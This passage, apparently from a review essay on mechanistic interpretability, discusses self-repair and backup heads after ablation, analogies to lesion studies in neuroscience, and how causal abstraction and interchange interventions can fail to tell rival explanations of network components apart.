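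Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ. The normal signal has λ = 1, a signal that favours neither answer has λ = 0, and the signal for the opposite answer has λ = −1. For most of the later directions they tested, the contribution E to the correct answer followed a straight line:

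E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the signal favours neither answer, and γ is how strongly the later component responds to the signal. If a component responded only to a failure, its contribution would stay constant until the signal became weak enough, then start to rise. Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope for 68 of 81 directions, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths reasonably well. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. They conclude that an ablation only reveals a response that already existed.

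This is good evidence against a mechanism that activates only after damage, at least on their task. But a negative slope doesn't show that a component works against the answer in the intact model. If own is 1.0 and γ is −0.4, the component contributes 0.6 with the normal signal and 1.0 with none, so it helps in both cases. A backup could be a component that always contributes less when others contribute more. Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this, since the backups already contributed 0.57 before the ablation and responded more strongly as the researchers removed more name movers. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that write words connected with truth or falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold for other components.

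A single model can contain both erasers and backups. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. These heads fetch information from earlier text. The backup heads contributed more and more, while copy suppression weakened almost to nothing. Cutting only the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backups didn't make the backups contribute more, which suggests that they also respond to changes in other components.

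Layers in some models also correct each other when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to write a vector that partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. An ablation in these models therefore removes both a contribution and the correction that would have followed. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

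### Silencing and destroying parts of the brain

Biologists have found that the effect of removing a part can depend on how they remove it. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches, whose song depends on several connected brain regions. Temporarily silencing one of these regions disrupts singing immediately. Permanently destroying it also disrupts singing, but the song later recovers. Someone who had only silenced the region would probably conclude that the bird can't sing without it. Otchy and colleagues, who reported the contrast in 2015, attributed the immediate loss to disruption of the circuits that the region feeds into.

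Self-repair makes a component look less important than it was, while disruption downstream, as in the finch experiment, makes it look more important. Ablating part of a network can cause either error. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, especially when researchers set a component's output to zero, and training does nothing to ensure that the model behaves sensibly in such a state.

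The timing also differs, since self-repair happens within a single run of a model with fixed weights, whereas the finches recover over time. Ablating a head is therefore more like silencing a region than destroying it. Removing a head, training the model further, and testing it again would more closely match the permanent lesion.

In another finch study, *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted inhibitory neurons in a song region. The song hardly changed for the first day or two, no longer resembled the original by the tenth day, and eventually recovered. How important these neurons appeared would therefore depend on the day the song was tested.

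The brain's control of eye movements provides a clearer parallel to backup heads. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each trigger rapid eye movements. According to *Methods matter*, permanently destroying either structure causes only a temporary impairment, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Testing each structure separately would suggest that neither matters much in the long run.

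### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues' distinction between causal relevance and causal role applies to the invented example. Removing the head shows that it is causally relevant, but determining whether the later component is a backup or an eraser requires removing that component separately.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar strategy in an experiment on mice by Li and colleagues (2016). While the mice waited to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor-planning area showed activity that predicted it. Each side might have maintained this activity independently, or the two might have depended on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the wait ended. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing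 one side alone would not have shown.

The result of even a well-controlled intervention can fit many possible functions. Mace describes experiments on the dentate gyrus, part of a circuit in the hippocampus. Researchers labelled cells there that were active while mice explored a new place, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice in a different place. When the mice returned to the original place, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of that place. Mace counts at least six functions that fit the result, including storing the whole memory, storing part of it, and acting as an index to a memory stored elsewhere. The researchers had chosen storage largely because earlier work had located memories in the dentate gyrus.

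Mace contrasts this appeal to background research with subtractive analysis, in which researchers start with several candidate functions and look for results that rule some of them out. Despite the name, this doesn't necessarily involve removing parts. Researchers may run many experiments, change the task while studying the same part, or compare parts to find which of them performs a function.

Bernier and colleagues (2017) used the method to test whether the dentate gyrus helps mice form memories or retrieve them. Inhibiting it during training impaired memory, but inhibiting it later, when the mice returned to the place where they had been shocked, didn't prevent retrieval. In another test, some mice had earlier experience of a similar but harmless place. Inhibiting the dentate gyrus made these mice freeze less in the dangerous place, and made mice without that experience freeze more in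 the harmless one. Both groups seemed to confuse the two places, which suggests that the dentate gyrus helps to distinguish similar memories during retrieval. Testing only whether mice could remember the shocks would have missed this and suggested that the dentate gyrus matters only for forming memories.

Mace considers subtractive analysis better because it tests functions against each other instead of assuming one and using it to interpret the result. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake as the memory researchers if they find that ablating a known induction head reduces accuracy on a new task and conclude that the head was matching and copying there too. The induction heads in the indirect-object circuit, for example, mainly pass on a position. Testing a model on prompts whose answers can't be copied is closer to subtractive analysis.

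The method can't show that researchers have considered the right candidate functions. Researchers still draw the candidates from earlier research and from what they want to explain, so an experiment may rule out every rival on the list even though the true function isn't on it. Mace recommends varying experimental tasks more instead of standardising them, but is undecided on whether current claims about the functions of circuit parts are justified.

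### Whether backup components have the function of backing up

On the causal-role view, whether a backup head has the function of backing up depends on the capacity under study. The backups' ability to replace the name movers explains much of how the model still gets the answer after an ablation. It explains nothing about how the intact model completes the sentence about Mary and John, where the backups contribute by adding a little to the right name. Cummins's definition allows both analyses. But an ordinary model uses its capacity to survive an ablation only in the laboratory, so that capacity is an odd basis for describing what a head does. LayerNorm also contributes to this capacity, so by the same reasoning it would have the function of repair too.

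On the selected-effect view, backing up is a function only if training kept the head because it compensated for failures. That claim is harder to defend, because nothing in the training text removes attention heads. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as an explanation. This method randomly disables parts of a network during training, and so trains it to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it might still strengthen backups in models that use it. They conjecture instead, without direct evidence, that gradient descent occasionally breaks components during training, which would favour networks that still work when this happens.

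A simpler explanation is that backup heads have an ordinary function and that compensation is a consequence of it. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also move names in other text without any ablation. These heads began moving names in the indirect-object task too when researchers gave them the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that both groups respond to a signal that a name needs moving, and that the earlier heads usually remove the signal by moving the name. In Fagerberg and Garson's terms, a backup head would then have the response function of moving a name when the signal is still present, and it would perform this function both on ordinary text and after an ablation.

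Erasers can also develop in models that weren't damaged during training. Patrawala and colleagues found no correction between neighbouring layers in untrained models. In OLMo 7B, it appeared between 5% and 21% of the way through training and then strengthened, even though weight decay tends to remove what isn't useful. This suggests that correction reduces loss on ordinary text, though it could also be a by-product of something else that does. If training did select for correction, removing a layer would harm the model less than expected, even if training never selected for self-repair.

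Researchers could look for the history that the selected-effect view requires by examining model checkpoints saved throughout training. They would need to find periods when the name movers failed and the backups lowered the loss by taking over. Training similar models with and without deliberately disabled heads would be easier, but stronger backups in the damaged models would show only that training can select for backing up, not that ordinary training does.

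## Testing whether two descriptions fit one component

Researchers can test a description of a component more directly by writing it into a simple algorithm that the network might be following. They then make matching changes to the component and to the corresponding variable in the algorithm, and compare the effects on the outputs. According to causal abstraction, the theory behind this test, the effects should be the same if the algorithm is a true but simplified description of the network.

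### The map and the condition

The test needs a map from the network to the algorithm. The map assigns a set of components to each variable and gives a rule for translating their activations into a value of that variable. No component may belong to two variables, but some components may belong to none. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the condition that the map has to meet. In simplified notation, for every permitted intervention i on the network,

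τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. Intervening and abstracting should commute, meaning that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm.

An algorithm can produce the same outputs as a network and still fail this condition because it reaches them by different steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement on internal steps explanatory faithfulness. It also matters which components are matched to the algorithm's variables, because agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents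 each variable (*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, 2026). A claim about what one induction head does is therefore partly a claim about which variable that head represents.

Nobody can try every intervention on a large network, so researchers usually rely on interchange interventions. They replace activations in a run on a base input with activations from a run on a source input, and use the algorithm to predict the resulting output. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network's output matches the prediction.

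### Choosing inputs that separate rival descriptions

Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. A researcher claims that one component, P, holds a + b, and that a later step adds c. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. If the claim is right, P holds 9 on the source input (4, 5, 6), and patching P's activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 9 + 3 = 12.

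Suppose it does. The result would also fit the claim that P holds b + c and a later step adds a, because P would then hold 11 on the source input and patching would give 11 + 1 = 12. A source input of (4, 5, 7) separates the two claims. Patching should give 9 + 3 = 12 if P holds a + b, but 12 + 1 = 13 if it holds b + c.

More generally, for a base input (a, b, c) and a source input (a′, b′, c′),

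if P holds a + b: output = a′ + b′ + c

if P holds b + c: output = a + b′ + c′

The two predictions are equal whenever a′ − a = c′ − c. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both differences were 3. A researcher who used only such pairs would find an IIA of 100% for both claims. If all the numbers were random digits from 0 to 9, the predictions would agree in only 6.7% of trials, so the false claim would have an IIA of about 6.7%. How much a high IIA supports a claim therefore depends on the test inputs, which should include cases where the most plausible rival claims make different predictions. Mace's subtractive analysis has the same requirement for experiments on the brain.

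### When the description becomes coarser

Task-level descriptions usually leave out detail. Suppose component P holds a + b, component Q holds c, and the final step adds them. The table shows three ways to make this description less detailed.

| Coarser algorithm | What becomes of P | What follows about P |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks only whether numbers are odd or even | It keeps its own variable: whether a + b is odd or even | The coarser description is true of P itself |
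| Has a single variable, the total, in place of P and Q | It shares that variable with Q | "Holds the total" is true only of P and Q as a group |
| Has only the inputs and the output | It has no variable | The algorithm leaves open what P does |

When the algorithm merges P and Q, the condition covers only interventions on both components together. Patching both from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 15, as the coarser algorithm predicts. Patching P alone gives 12, which is neither the base total nor the source total. No change to the merged variable corresponds to that intervention.

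Geiger and colleagues give an example of a shared variable in a small network that compares two pairs of inputs. The algorithm checks whether the inputs in each pair are the same, then whether the two answers agree. Two units in the network deal with the first pair:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The inputs are the same exactly when h₁ and h₂ are both zero. Neither unit is enough by itself, since h₁ is also zero when x₁ is smaller than x₂. "Detects sameness" therefore describes the pair of units, while h₁ alone measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂. The network's output also depends on four more units in the next layer, which correspond to no variable in the algorithm.

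If an algorithm describes how a model does a task, and a component holds a variable that affects the result, then both a mechanistic and a task-level description fit that component. It performs an operation, and the value it produces is a step in the task. If several components share the variable, the task-level description isn't true of any one of them alone, but each may still contribute to the task. Cummins's definition counts that contribution as a function. Fagerberg and Garson would assign the function to the group and consider it a fallacy of division to attribute it to one component. The test can show which components share the variable, but not which view of function is correct.

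Redundancy makes the result harder to interpret. If several induction heads raise the logit of the same token, patching one of them may not change the model's prediction, even though patching all of them does. The variable "token to copy" then corresponds to the group of heads, although each head performs the whole operation.

### Many explanations that pass

For some networks, researchers can check every possible explanation and find that many pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search this way. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

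Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, then listed every way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms, looked for sets of neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables, and found 159 assignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

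The problem got worse in larger networks. When each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that started from algorithms. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

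The counts may overstate how much the interpretations really conflict. Suppose a neuron's activation is the number of 1s among two inputs. The neuron computes "or" if activations above 0.5 count as true, and "and" if the threshold is 1.5. A search would list these as two interpretations, but both are true and are coarser versions of "counts the ones". Similarly, a value that passes unchanged through two layers has two correct locations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so an incorrect explanation has few chances to fail.

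But some of the explanations do conflict. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A". These methods have different intermediate steps, so they are rival accounts of how a given set of neurons produces the answer. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because a difference of one neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

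Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. The XOR results don't refute this, because they concern which explanations the usual tests can distinguish. But if a unique explanation exists, passing these tests isn't enough to identify it.

### Maps that do the work themselves

In the addition example, the researcher named the component P before testing it. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers also search for it with an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates for a layer's activations. They patch one of the new coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, trains the map to make the network match the algorithm as often as possible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes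 that more than one such map can connect the same network to the same algorithm.

When a patching test allows a search for coordinates, rival algorithms can both pass. Suppose that three neurons hold a, b and c separately, and the network adds all three in a single step. A researcher can describe a and b by their sum and difference instead. Patching only the sum from the input (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) changes a to 4 and b to 5, so the output is 12, as expected if the network first calculates a + b. The researcher can also describe b and c by their sum and difference. Patching only that sum changes b to 5.5 and c to 6.5, so the output is 13, as expected if the network first calculates b + c. Both algorithms pass on every input, although the network calculates neither sum as a separate step.

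With more flexible maps, almost any description can pass the test. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if a network solves a task, then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some map matches the network to it perfectly. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, that every output can still be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The match is possible because, when a layer retains the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can in effect compute the algorithm's answer after an intervention and set the activations to produce it.

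Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, in one experiment on a small network that had to judge whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, which can only stretch, rotate or mix coordinates in fixed proportions, the IIA for two of the algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held the variables. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer pointed to a particular location. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

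They then tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm with a variable for the order of the names. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, but non-linear maps could match them to the algorithm. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to do the task only after about 3,000 steps. An IIA of 100% can therefore reflect what the map has learned, even when the network can't do the task.

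Testing a map on names that were not in its training data may be a way to detect this. When the researchers did so, the IIA was low. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map will work on new ones.

### Which limits on the map are justified

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it makes causal abstraction useless. Even a contrived map specifies how to control the network's behaviour by changing one of the algorithm's variables at a time. If the goal is only to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they find it hard to see what else to require of the map. But researchers usually want to predict how a model will behave on inputs they have not tried. A map that works only on the inputs used to find it is a poor guide to new ones, so this goal justifies stricter limits on the map.

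Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The system computes the answer in one step and separately records whether the first pair matches, but its output ignores the record. Because the record and the answer together reveal whether the second pair matches, the system passes, under a suitable translation, as one that judges each pair and then compares the judgements. But setting the variable for the first pair to "same" requires changing the record and also replacing the rule that produces the answer. Many people would deny that the system really follows the two-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether the algorithm helps us predict how the system handles new objects, such as arrows after training on shapes and faces.

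Another reason to use only linear maps is that a later component can easily use information available through a fixed matrix multiplication, whereas a complicated non-linear code might be available only to the researcher's map. In Sutter and colleagues' experiment on names, the success of linear maps followed the model's own performance fairly closely during training. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. Using only linear maps still means assuming that networks store information linearly. Some small recurrent networks store sequences of symbols non-linearly, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable stored this way in a large pretrained language model.

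Naming the component in advance is an even stricter limit. It is right when the claim is about a particular neuron or head, but it would be too strict as a general rule. In an earlier experiment on comparing pairs, Geiger and others could not match the algorithm's variables to sets of neurons until they rotated the coordinates.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what sets a variable's value from what that value does to the output. A linear map can take these from two unrelated directions in the network and join them into what looks like one component.

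Suppose a layer holds two values, g and v. The value g records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on the output, while the model uses a plural verb if v is above zero. "The man" gives g = −1 and v = −0.5, and "the woman" gives g = 1 and v = −0.5, so both get a singular verb. We can also describe the layer by g + v and g − v. If we patch only the sum from "the woman" into "the man", it changes from −1.5 to 0.5 while the difference stays at −0.5, which gives g = 0 and v = 0.5. The model then switches to a plural verb, which makes it look as if the subject's gender determines the verb's number.

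The researchers found a map of this kind in Pythia 1B, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Nobody would seriously propose that the model works this way, but their other case involves a plausible algorithm. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for whether to carry one to the tens digit. Patching that variable from a sum with no carry, such as 18 + 11, should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a two-dimensional part of the model's activations that let them make changes like this. But removing it only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing random parts of the same size. The researchers acknowledge that self-repair might have hidden some of the effect, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on this part to add.

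They also mapped how the output changed as they moved activations within these two dimensions. The direction that separated inputs with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. In a comparison case, where the model does match verbs to singular and plural subjects, the two directions could line up. Comparing the directions helps check whether one component both tracks a property and uses it in the task. Showing that one part of the network carries some information and that changing a nearby part affects the output doesn't establish that a single component does both.

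### Different levels and real rivals

Two descriptions of a component are compatible if one is a less detailed version of the other. "Holds a + b" and "holds whether a + b is odd or even" can both be true, because the sum determines its parity. "Holds a + b" and "holds b + c" are incompatible if each is meant to describe exactly what P contributes, because neither value determines the other and some patches would give different outputs depending on which description is true. Méloux and colleagues similarly count explanations as incompatible only if they have the same explanatory goal and simplify the network in the same way, so explanations at different levels of abstraction can coexist.

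It is an open question whether the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit pass on a token or its position. Both descriptions are at the same level. Suppose the base input is "lamp river coin lamp" and a later component would use the position to fetch the token. The table gives the predicted next token after patching the head's output from each source input.

| Source input | If the head passes on the token | If the head passes on the position |
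|---|---|---|
| lamp glove coin lamp | glove | river |
| coin lamp river lamp | river | coin |

The head might pass on both, and the result would then depend on which information later components use. So a result on repeated text alone couldn't rule out that the head also passes on the position.

Causal abstraction can test the description "supports in-context learning" only after someone proposes an algorithm for in-context learning, because this description is neither a rival to the copying description nor a coarser version of it. For repeated text, the algorithm might find an earlier match and continue from there, and the token the head copies could be one of the algorithm's variables. For learning from solved examples, the algorithm might infer a rule and apply it to a new case. A head that carries only a copied token would not normally hold the rule by itself, though it might do so jointly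 with other components. The same head could therefore have its own task-level function when a model repeats text, but share one with other components or have none when the model learns from examples.
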